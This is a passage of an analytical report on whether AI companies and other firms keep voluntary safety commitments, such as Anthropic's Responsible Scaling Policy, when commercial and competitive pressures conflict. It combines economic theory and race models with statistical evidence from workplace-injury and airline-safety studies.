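# Whether organisations keep their safety commitments when commercial incentives conflict with them

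## What a safety commitment is, and what it means for one to survive

A safety commitment is a public statement that an organisation will do something, or refrain from doing it, for the sake of safety, even to its own disadvantage. An oil company makes one when it promises to shut a well if the pressure passes a stated limit. So does an AI company that promises to withhold a model until the company can stop people from using it to build weapons. The organisation gives up little when it makes the promise. It may have to give up more later, and by then pressure from shareholders and rivals may make it reluctant to do so. This problem is pressing in AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of the world's AI policy rests on voluntary action by companies, with no penalty for those that fail to act.

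A value statement such as "safety is our first priority" is not a commitment, because no particular act would break it. A forecast or a goal is not a commitment either, because it only describes what an organisation expects or hopes to do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a list of safety goals and says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic may look bad if it misses one of these goals, but it will not have broken a promise.

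A legal duty binds an organisation whether or not it still agrees. California's Senate Bill 53 turns some commitments into legal duties by requiring large AI developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies). According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the penalty for non-compliance is up to $1 million per violation. But the company still writes the policy, and may lawfully change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

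In practice, a commitment can be hard to distinguish from a value statement. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on eight promises made to the White House in 2023, they found that the wording gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. One promise, for example, was to "empower" trust and safety teams. They had to break the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. As a rough test, a promise is closer to a value statement if nobody can describe in advance an act that would break it.

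### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. (The Californian law sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.) Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve. The earliest was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One example is the ability to give significant help with a biological weapon to someone with only basic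 technical training. The safeguards aim to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not ready. METR found that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve included provisions for revising the framework.

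A developer that pauses risks losing revenue, investment and staff because the leading companies are close together. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where often only a few months separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). A company with one of the best models can charge for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from nothing to roughly $10 billion within three years, according to Dubach's commentary *Two Anthropics*. Investors also pay for the prospect of more revenue. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). Dubach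 also sets out the argument that being at the frontier helps a company hire the best safety researchers, which gives even a cautious developer a safety reason to hurry.

### Tested and untested commitments

A safety commitment is tested when its conditions arise and keeping it means giving up money, time or market position. Until then, the commitment has not yet survived a test, because the organisation has not shown that it will keep it under those conditions.

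The RSP contains an example of each kind. It required a set of protections, called ASL-3, once Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company decided it had reached that point and switched the protections on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, describes the work involved in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve customers, deal with complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, decide on requests for exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to misuse without something very like the RSP, though he is unsure the result was worth the effort. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter, but the episode did test the commitment,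 because keeping it was a real burden. The pause commitment in the same policy was never tested, because Anthropic removed it in February 2026, before its conditions had arisen.

This makes it hard to measure how often commitments survive. Counting only tested commitments overstates survival, because it leaves out promises that companies withdrew when they saw a test coming. A count of all commitments also overstates it if it credits a company for promises it has never had to give anything up to keep. For example, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That commitment has not yet been tested, so it can't be counted as kept or broken.

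A company can also give something up for safety without keeping an earlier commitment. Amodei presented the six-week delay as a new and higher standard that Anthropic had set itself. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but not that it will do so because it had promised to.

### Five ways a commitment ends

A commitment ends most plainly through *open breach*, when the organisation visibly breaks a rule that is still in force and whose conditions are met. A developer would do this if it released a model that crossed a threshold in the developer's framework without the safeguards the framework required. An organisation that writes its own rules has little reason to breach one openly, since it can usually change the rule first. Such a change is a *formal revision*, in which the organisation alters the text by its own procedure and publishes the result.

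In a *quiet lapse*, the organisation stops doing what it promised, or never starts, without announcing it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, still listed four of the sixteen as having published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Earlier, at the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeated a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024. Lapses are hard to see from outside, particularly when a company keeps a policy in place but doesn't change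 its daily practice, a pattern that scholars of organisations call decoupling.

*Reinterpretation* means keeping a commitment's wording but narrowing its meaning. The argument over Anthropic's pause commitment was partly about this. Before the policy was revised, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Afterwards he said he had claimed only that the conditions were clear, and had never said they would stay the same. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz presents this exchange alongside testimony from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it, but notes that the company had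 always kept the right to revise the policy. The old policy contained both a pause rule and a power to amend it, and the two sides disagree about which of these an ordinary reader would have taken to be the promise.

Finally, an organisation may replace its old promise with a *weaker promise*. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment and promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also moved a demanding standard of protection against theft by foreign states from its own obligations to its recommendations for the whole industry. These endings can overlap. The RSP of February 2026 is both a "revision", which describes how the text changed, and a "weaker promise", which describes what was left. When counting which commitments survive, a commitment has ended if the organisation no longer has to do what it originally said it would do, even if it had good reasons for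 the change.

### Learning or retreat

Companies sometimes have good reasons to loosen a commitment. A rule written in 2023 for AI systems that did not yet exist may turn out to be useless or harmful, and Karnofsky complains that readers treat any loosening as dishonourable when they should judge it on its merits. Some commenters on his post, in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argue instead that a company that can change its promise at any time has not committed itself to anything. Taken strictly, this would mean that none of the twelve frameworks counts as a commitment, since all of them allow revision. A more useful view is that a changeable promise binds a company to the extent that changing it hurts the company. Karnofsky's account of the original purpose fits this view. He hoped that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short, and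 thought that this did not require ironclad commitments.

Timing is the first thing to check. A company that amends a rule years before it binds has less to gain than one that amends it the week before a launch, and Mowshowitz, a severe critic of Anthropic's change, credits the company for announcing it in advance. But it matters more whether the company could already foresee what compliance would require than whether the rule had begun to bind. Anthropic changed its rule before it began to bind, yet Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standard in that time without a pause or something with a similar effect.

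A company's reasons for changing a commitment also matter. The Seoul signatories promised to explain publicly any change of approach, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so failing to explain a change already counts against a company. If it does give reasons, the test is whether they would still hold if the rule were easy to keep. Karnofsky claims that the old policy distorted risk assessment because declaring a threshold crossed would trigger enormous costs, which is at least partly a criticism of the policy's design. Anthropic's main argument, as Williams and Freund summarise it, was that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it slowed down alone. Williams and Freund largely accept this argument, and it may be correct. But it rests on the commercial cost of keeping the promise, and the promise was supposed to withstand competitive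 pressure.

It also matters whether the replacement serves the same purpose and whether outsiders can check it. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative opinion of the new RSP but warmed to it because of the risk reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The revision is mixed on all three criteria. The reporting rules reflect more learning, while dropping the pause commitment reflects more retreat. Whether a change was right is a separate question from whether the company should answer for it. Habryka, for example, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but also that it should answer for having broken its word.

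### Survival over long periods

Even a small yearly risk of abandonment can end many commitments over time. If a commitment has a constant chance *p* of being abandoned each year, the share remaining after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, about 60% of commitments remain after 10 years and 28% after 25, with half gone by the middle of the fourteenth year. The 5% is invented, and nobody has measured such a rate for AI companies. At 2%, the shares remaining after 10 and 25 years would be 82% and 60%; at 10%, they would be 35% and 7%. For nine commitments in ten to last 25 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.4%.

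The oldest AI frameworks are only about three years old, which is too short a record to distinguish a 5% yearly risk of losing a commitment from a 2% risk. Out of twelve commitments, we would expect to lose 1.7 over three years at the higher risk and 0.7 at the lower, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Assuming a constant failure rate is also unrealistic. Suppose a commitment has no chance of being broken in ordinary years and a 40% chance each time it is seriously tested. Then 36% of such commitments would survive a decade with two tests, and all would survive a decade with none, so a long record without tests is little evidence that a commitment would survive one. Failures may also cluster. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

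### Hypocrisy and profit-seeking

When a company drops a principle for money, people can object to its hypocrisy or to its profit-seeking, and the two objections are easy to confuse. A company can seek profit without being hypocritical, because hypocrisy means publicly claiming a moral standard, and gaining credit for it, while acting against it.

Hypocrisy and profit-seeking can occur separately. A laboratory that wins praise for promising to publish every accident, then hides one to spare a well-liked colleague, is hypocritical but earns nothing by it. A developer that has never promised any safety testing, and openly releases models as fast as customers will pay for them, is seeking profit, perhaps recklessly, but is not pretending otherwise. Most real disputes involve both. Some commenters on Karnofsky's post objected that people had relied on the promise when choosing careers, while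 another was astonished that so few had mentioned how rich the company's leaders stood to become.

The hypocrisy penalty is the extra condemnation an actor receives for breaking a standard it had claimed to hold. Measuring it requires comparing the same act, with the same profit, by an organisation that claimed the standard and by one that did not. Habryka charges that the promise won Anthropic's staff social acceptance for working there. Honestly announcing that the promise has changed does not undo any acceptance they had already gained from it.

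### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers both how organisations behave and how the public reacts. Even a careful audit can miss conduct that isn't publicly documented. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question when they found no adequate public document, so a firm that kept its promise in private scored the same as one that ignored it.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
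|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why breaking a promise would pay, under stated assumptions | How often organisations do it |
| Statistics from other industries | Whether safety worsens as commercial pressure rises, across many firms | Often the cause, and whether the pattern carries over to AI |
| Case history | Who decided what, in which order, and what they knew | How typical the case is, since famous failures attract the historians |
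| Audit | Whether public proof of performance exists | What happens in private |
| Comparison of texts | Which words changed, and when | Whether practice changed with them |
| Legal analysis | Who has the power to enforce a promise | Whether they would use it |
| Decision record | What an organisation did when caution had a price | What it would do at a higher price |
| Experiment | Whether hypocrisy or greed causes the condemnation, because the researcher can vary one and hold the other fixed | Whether anger at an invented company carries over to a real one |
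| Field data | What customers, employees and investors did after a reversal | Their motives |
| Polls | What people say they want | What they would give up to get it |

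## Theory: why commitments erode under competition, and what could hold them

A company can make a safety commitment sincerely and still have good reason to drop it later. Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when it is best to make now but will not be best to keep later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even well-intentioned governments that plan well face this problem. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not protect houses there. Once the houses exist, its best choice is to build dams and levees. Builders foresee this and build, so the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. The background paper for the two economists' shared Nobel Prize (2004) describes the same problem in tax and monetary policy.

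### A pause commitment worth making and worth breaking

Suppose an AI developer is considering promising to pause if its models cross one capability threshold. In this invented example, the promise is worth $30 million to the company if people believe it, through easier hiring, customers' trust and goodwill from regulators. The company estimates a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. If it does, pausing would cost $200 million, and breaking the promise would cost $80 million in lost trust.

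| Company's plan | Expected value if people believe the promise | Expected value if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, and pause if the threshold comes | 30 − 10% × 200 = 10 | −20 |
| Promise, and carry on regardless | 30 − 10% × 80 = 22 | −8 |
| No promise | 0 | 0 |

A company that fully intends to pause expects to gain 10 from the promise (a benefit of 30, minus a 10% chance of losing 200), so it makes the promise. If the threshold is reached, the company has already received the 30 and must choose between losing 200 by pausing and losing 80 by carrying on, so it carries on. A company will make the promise and later break it whenever the loss from pausing is greater than the loss from breaking the promise, but less than the benefit of the promise divided by the chance of having to keep it. Here the loss from pausing is 200, which lies between 80 and 300 (30 divided by 0.1).

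An insincere company does even better than a sincere one, as long as people believe it. Outsiders who work this out will believe neither company, and the sincere one then loses the 10 it could have gained from a trusted promise. It would be better off if it could bind itself to keep its promise. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives a legal example. Corporations benefit from the "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them.

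The example also suggests when a company will withdraw its promise. Suppose that withdrawing it openly, before the threshold is crossed, loses the company only 20 in trust. If the chance of crossing the threshold is 10%, a company that plans to carry on regardless expects to lose only 8 by leaving the promise in place, so it has no reason to withdraw. Once the chance passes 25%, the expected loss is more than 20, and the company does better to withdraw. Formal revisions should therefore come when crossing the threshold has become a real prospect but has not yet happened.

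Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years. A developer could adopt a similar waiting period for any change that weakens its safety framework. Two years is a long time in AI, though. Kydland and Prescott's case for rules holds even when the policymaker understands the system perfectly, but developers lack that understanding, so the delay could leave them stuck with a bad rule. An exception for emergencies would help, but the company would be tempted to treat a rival's product launch as one.

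### Profit is easier to measure than safety

Time inconsistency involves a decision to break a promise, but safety can also lose out without one, through ordinary management, because revenue and launch dates are easy to measure and accidents that never happened are not. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

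The mathematics is short if we leave out the worker's dislike of risk. An engineer spends *t*₁ hours on product work and *t*₂ hours on safety work, with rewards of *a*₁ and *a*₂ per hour. She chooses her hours to maximise

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C* is the cost to her of working, which depends only on her total hours. An extra hour tires her equally whichever task she spends it on, so she gives it to the task that pays more. If her employer can't measure safety work, *a*₂ is zero, and any bonus for product work, however small, takes all her time away from safety. Real engineers also care about their work for its own sake, which softens the result. But the direction is the same, and it needs no bad intentions from anyone.

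Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of output. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it. They also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and restricting the competing activity directly. A pause commitment is a restriction of this kind. It lets a company that can't reward safety work properly remove the reward for launching without it.

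AI developers would find these remedies hard to apply in full. Staff and executives who own shares have a strong incentive to raise revenue, and the company can't weaken it without changing how it pays them. Creating a separate safety team protects its members' time for safety work, but they still have to ask for computing power and launch delays from managers whose results are measurable. Measuring some safety work more closely can also lead a company to neglect the rest. Karnofsky worries that the RSP's emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to invest too little in dull, general security work.

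### Decoupling

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan explained in 1977 how decoupling, in which a policy never affects daily work, can suit an organisation. Outsiders often can't judge whether the organisation does its job well, so they look for signs of good management, such as a written policy or a dedicated department. The organisation adopts these to win approval. Following the policy in full would get in the way of the work, so managers keep the policy separate from the work and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Unlike time inconsistency, decoupling doesn't require a later temptation, because the organisation may have gained everything it wanted as soon as the policy was published.

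Bromley and Powell (2012) described a different kind of gap, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does little to achieve its stated purpose. A developer might run every test in its safety framework on schedule, yet learn little about whether the model is dangerous. An auditor who checked only for compliance would still pass that developer, so compliance is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

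### Drift and turnover

Even a policy that starts out shaping daily work can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation moving within three boundaries, which mark where it would go bankrupt, overload its staff or risk an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary.

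Gradual erosion of safety is hard to notice because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so a lapse in one layer does no harm while the others hold. For example, an AI company might have three independent safeguards, which are testing before release, filters on the live product and monitoring of users. If each misses 1% of dangerous cases, all three fail together in one case in a million. If each team then relaxes until its safeguard misses 10%, they fail together in one case in a thousand. The danger has grown a thousandfold, although each safeguard is only ten times worse and the teams have probably seen no accident. The real rate of joint failure could be higher still, because the same commercial pressure acts on all three teams and their failures may not be independent.

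Rasmussen applies this account to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people had dealt with the ship's stability, the harbour berths, the passenger numbers and the sailing schedule, each trying to save time or money, and none could easily see how their choices combined. He argues that such an accident is waiting to happen, and that removing the error that triggered it would only have delayed it. NASA's space shuttle programme is another well-known case that this account might explain. The argument's weakness is that Rasmussen reasons backwards from disasters documented in court reports, which don't cover organisations that came under the same pressure and stayed safe.

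There is some reason to think that many organisations did stay safe. According to the abstract of a 1989 World Bank workshop, some "high reliability" organisations have learned to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary. A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift Rasmussen described, which supports the logic of his account but can't show how often real organisations drift.

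Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies, safety campaigns and extra safety margins. Campaigns counter commercial pressure only while they last, and people tend to adapt to extra margin until they have used it up. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Capability thresholds are an attempt to make the boundary visible for AI, but it is still hard to see. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

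Turnover can speed up the drift. When a company relaxes its standards, the employees who object most have the strongest reason to leave, and fewer people remain to object the next time. In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 30 would fight to keep a safety commitment. Each year 20% of these defenders leave, along with 5% of everyone else, and 15% of their replacements are defenders. After five years the company has about 14 defenders, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer with a strong reputation for safety might attract enough committed recruits to reverse this decline, and a public resignation can embarrass a company into changing course.

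### Races between developers

The mechanisms described so far could operate in a company with no close rival. A race adds another, because a cautious developer can fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a transformative AI system first, where each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about each other's progress.

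In a smaller example of these incentives, two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The chance of disaster is 2% if the winner was careful and 10% if it was hasty. Each developer wins half the time if both are careful or both are hasty, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. The table shows how a developer's expected result depends on how much it would lose in a disaster.

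| Cost of a disaster to each developer | Both careful | Hasty against a careful rival | Careful against a hasty rival | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 30 | −4 | −64 | −50 |

When the loss from a disaster is 100, each developer does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 48 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is between about 469 and 1,875, each does better by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 1,875, each does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

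Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends largely on how bad they think a disaster would be for themselves. Most of the harm would fall on other people, which makes the dilemma more likely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that cooperation becomes easier when developers trust each other, share the gains from caution and the losses from a disaster, and stand to lose little if a rival cheats. Karnofsky thinks the real situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company that expected to lose a careful race might prefer a hasty one even if everyone else would agree to slow down.

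### When a unilateral pause lowers total risk

Suppose that one critical system will determine the outcome, and that a developer has a chance *p* of building it first if it carries on and a smaller chance *q* if it pauses. Its system carries a risk *h* of catastrophe without the pause and a lower risk *l* with it. A rival's system carries a risk *r*. Total risk is *ph* + (1 − *p*)*r* if the developer carries on, and *ql* + (1 − *q*)*r* if it pauses. Subtracting one from the other, the pause lowers total risk when

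*q*(*h* − *l*) > (*p* − *q*)(*r* − *h*).

The left side is the risk that the pause removes, which is the chance that the developer still comes first multiplied by how much safer the pause makes its system. The right side is the risk that the pause adds by handing over the lead, which is the chance that the lead changes hands multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival's system is than the developer's would have been without a pause. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than that, the right side is zero or negative, and any pause that makes the developer's system safer helps.

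For an invented example, let *p* be 50%, *h* 6%, *l* 3% and *r* 10%. Total risk is 8% if the developer carries on.

| Kind of pause | Developer's chance of still coming first | Risk from a rival's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 10% | 7.2% |
| Long | 20% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Long, and rivals become a little more careful | 20% | 9% | 7.8% |
| Short, and rivals hurry to take advantage | 40% | 12% | 8.4% |

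The two pauses differ only in how much of the lead the developer gives up, but the short one helps and the long one does harm. With these figures, a pause is worthwhile if the developer keeps at least a 29% chance of coming first. But the formula assumes that rivals don't react, and the last two rows show that even a small reaction can reverse the answer. After a long pause, a rival will probably build the critical system, so cutting the rivals' risk by one percentage point matters more than cutting the developer's own by three.

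Anthropic used this kind of argument when it gave up its pause commitment. The argument is valid, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows and that a developer has an interest in getting wrong. Two companies can each believe that the other is more dangerous and conclude that they must not pause, though at most one of them can be right about the other. The argument is also weaker against a short pause than against an indefinite one, and it barely applies to safeguards that don't slow a company down. Being overtaken also matters less if the danger comes from every careless model on the market rather than from whichever system comes first.

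### What could hold a commitment in place

In the earlier example, the company broke its promise because lost trust cost it only 80. That figure depends on how far ahead the company looks. Suppose trust is worth 20 a year for as long as the company keeps it. If the company discounts the future at 25% a year, the trust is worth 80 today and the company breaks its promise. At 10%, the same trust is worth 200, which equals the cost of pausing, and at any lower rate the company pauses. Schelling points out that many agreements hold only because both sides expect to deal with each other again, and value those dealings more than the gain from cheating once. A race for a decisive prize weakens this incentive, because a company that believes the next two years will settle everything has little reason to protect its reputation after that.

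Reputation also works only if people can see both the promise and the breach. Schelling therefore advises tying a commitment to visible acts, even if the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, and leaving little room for judgement. He points out that someone who wants to back down looks for a way to reinterpret the commitment that others will accept, and that every visible loophole makes the commitment less credible from the start. On this view, a developer's right to revise its safety framework is such a loophole.

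A company that can't rely on its reputation could post a bond. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, which makes his claim true. In the pause example, a bond of slightly more than 120, added to the 80 in lost trust, would make pausing the cheaper choice. The company never forfeits the bond if it keeps its word, so it gets back the gain of 10 that it lost when nobody believed it, less the cost of tying up the money. The bond has to be in proportion to the stakes, though. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's law allows per violation, would make almost no difference to this company.

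Whoever holds the bond must also refuse to cancel it. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. He suggests making bets with many people, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. An AI developer's investors would have the same motive to get a bond cancelled. They might even have a good argument if the rule had turned out to be useless, since a bond makes bad promises just as hard to escape.

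Conditional commitments deal more directly with the race, because a developer that promises to pause if its main rivals do the same avoids handing them the lead. In the race example, this promise is enough when each developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster, because each then wants to be careful as long as the other is. When each would lose only 100, each would still gain by cheating, so the promise needs a penalty. In both cases, developers must be able to see what their rivals are doing. Otherwise, each can wait for the other to go first or claim that the other has already broken the deal. An escape clause has the same weakness, since the company that wants to use it usually decides whether its conditions have been met.

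Small steps can reduce the risk of going first. Schelling describes two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first, but if they divide the money into small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution. Developers could slow down in stages, or begin by exchanging test results. This suits measures that developers can divide into steps and check, but it won't help if a single secret training run can decide the race.

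Customers may also pay for safety, in which case the commitment costs less or even makes money. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the benefit goes to people who aren't party to the sale. Commercial demand should therefore support protections that customers can see and benefit from more than protections against rare disasters that would mostly harm other people.

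Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) are more hopeful about promises that a company doesn't yet keep. They argue that talking about ideals, which they call aspirational talk, can help bring the practice about. A company announces a standard it can't meet, employees and critics quote the standard back to it, and managers find it easier to improve than to keep explaining the gap. Karnofsky similarly says that a publicly declared goal helped departments with other priorities work together on the ASL-3 protections. But without a time limit, the theory can excuse almost any hypocrisy. A company that is working towards its stated ideals should get closer to meeting them over the years, and it needs people inside or outside who can hold it to them.

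### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What we should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Companies make promises when a test seems remote and weaken them as it comes nearer |
| Measured profit | Safety work shrinks where pay depends on launches or revenue, even if the policy stays the same |
| Decoupling | Practice hardly changes when the company adopts a policy, and the company resists inspection |
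| Drift | Standards slip through many small changes, with no clear decision and no immediate harm |
| Turnover | Leavers care more about safety than stayers, and standards fall further after they go |
| Race | Companies take less care as rivals catch up, and more when they have a comfortable lead |
| Reputation and bonds | Commitments survive when outsiders can see a breach and the company has a lot to lose by it |
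| Conditional commitments | Rivals slow down together once they can check on each other |
| Safety that customers pay for | Protections for customers last longer than protections for everyone else |
| Aspirational talk | Practice moves towards the promise over time, especially after people quote the promise back |

Several of these theories predict that commitments will weaken, so we can infer little about the cause from a weakened commitment alone. But if a developer with a long lead over its rivals still drops a pause commitment when the threshold comes near, the race can't be the main explanation, and the ordinary cost of pausing probably is. Decoupling and aspirational talk look identical on the day a company publishes a policy that it doesn't follow. To tell them apart, we need records of what the company did before the policy, soon after it and several years later.

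## Statistical studies of commercial pressure and safety in other industries

Older industries have kept safety records for long enough to test some of these predictions. Unlike Rasmussen's court reports, the records cover companies that stayed safe as well as those that had disasters. Research on expired corporate climate targets tracks companies' promises, but most studies of these safety records measure only safety, so they can't show whether a commitment would have made a company safer. The exceptions are the studies of Responsible Care, a voluntary code in the chemical industry.

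### Working towards a financial target

Investors can react badly when a large listed company's quarterly earnings fall even slightly short of stock market analysts' forecasts. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A company that meets its forecast exactly, or beats it by a cent or two, has often had to cut costs or speed up work to do so. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) treated companies with such results as under pressure and examined whether more of their workers were injured.

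Caskey and Ozel matched injury records from the American workplace safety regulator to each workplace's parent company. The data run from 2002 to 2011 and contain more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that met their earnings forecasts or beat them by up to two cents, and 3.69 at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them by more than two cents. In a company of 10,000 people, that gap would mean about 55 more recorded injuries a year. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher at companies that just met or beat their forecasts.

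The details fit the theory that managers neglect what they can't easily measure. In the pressured companies, injuries rose when output per employee rose and when discretionary spending, which includes safety training and supervision, fell. The link between pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that rely on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. UCLA Anderson Review reports that injury rates among the pressured companies were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower where insurance was expensive.

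The main weakness is that companies that land just above a forecast may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, because nobody assigned companies to the pressured group at random. The comparison group also includes companies that narrowly missed their forecasts. Many of these had probably tried just as hard to meet them, in which case the true effect of pressure is larger than the measured one.

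Airlines allow a test with more serious accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and asked whether an airline had more accidents after a less profitable year. Her comparison is between more and less profitable airlines, and between good and bad years at the same airline. She used the previous year's profits because a crash can itself reduce profits in the year it happens. In her basic model,

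expected accidents = departures × exp(−0.969 × operating margin + other factors),

where the operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, and the other factors include flight length, experience and the calendar year. If the margin rises by 7.6 percentage points, a typical difference in her data, the expected accident rate falls by about 7%, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

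Accidents are rare, so this estimate is imprecise, and its standard error of 0.537 makes it compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a very slight rise. The estimate becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself in other years. This counts against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety, since that would mostly explain differences between airlines.

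The link between profitability and safety was strongest among small airlines and absent among large ones, although the accident figures alone are too sparse to rule out an equal effect on both groups. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the large airlines more closely, or that large airlines could borrow more easily in a bad year. She also found no increase in accident risk after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. More competition does not necessarily make an industry less safe, even if its poorer companies have more accidents.

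A later study suggests that a company's distance from its profit target matters more than its wealth. Madsen, of Brigham Young University (BYU), examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. He found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU. Every 10% of distance from the profit target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This agrees with Caskey and Ozel, because a small saving matters most to a manager who is just short of a target, but it conflicts with Rose on very bad years. The two airline studies cover different periods and measure financial health differently, so they don't settle whether companies in serious financial trouble are more dangerous than companies that have nearly reached their target.

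### Changes of ownership

A sale can change the pressure on an organisation while leaving its buildings and work largely unchanged. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their share of American skilled nursing homes rose from under 1% in 2005 to 9% in 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) used individual patients' records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to find out what happened to them.

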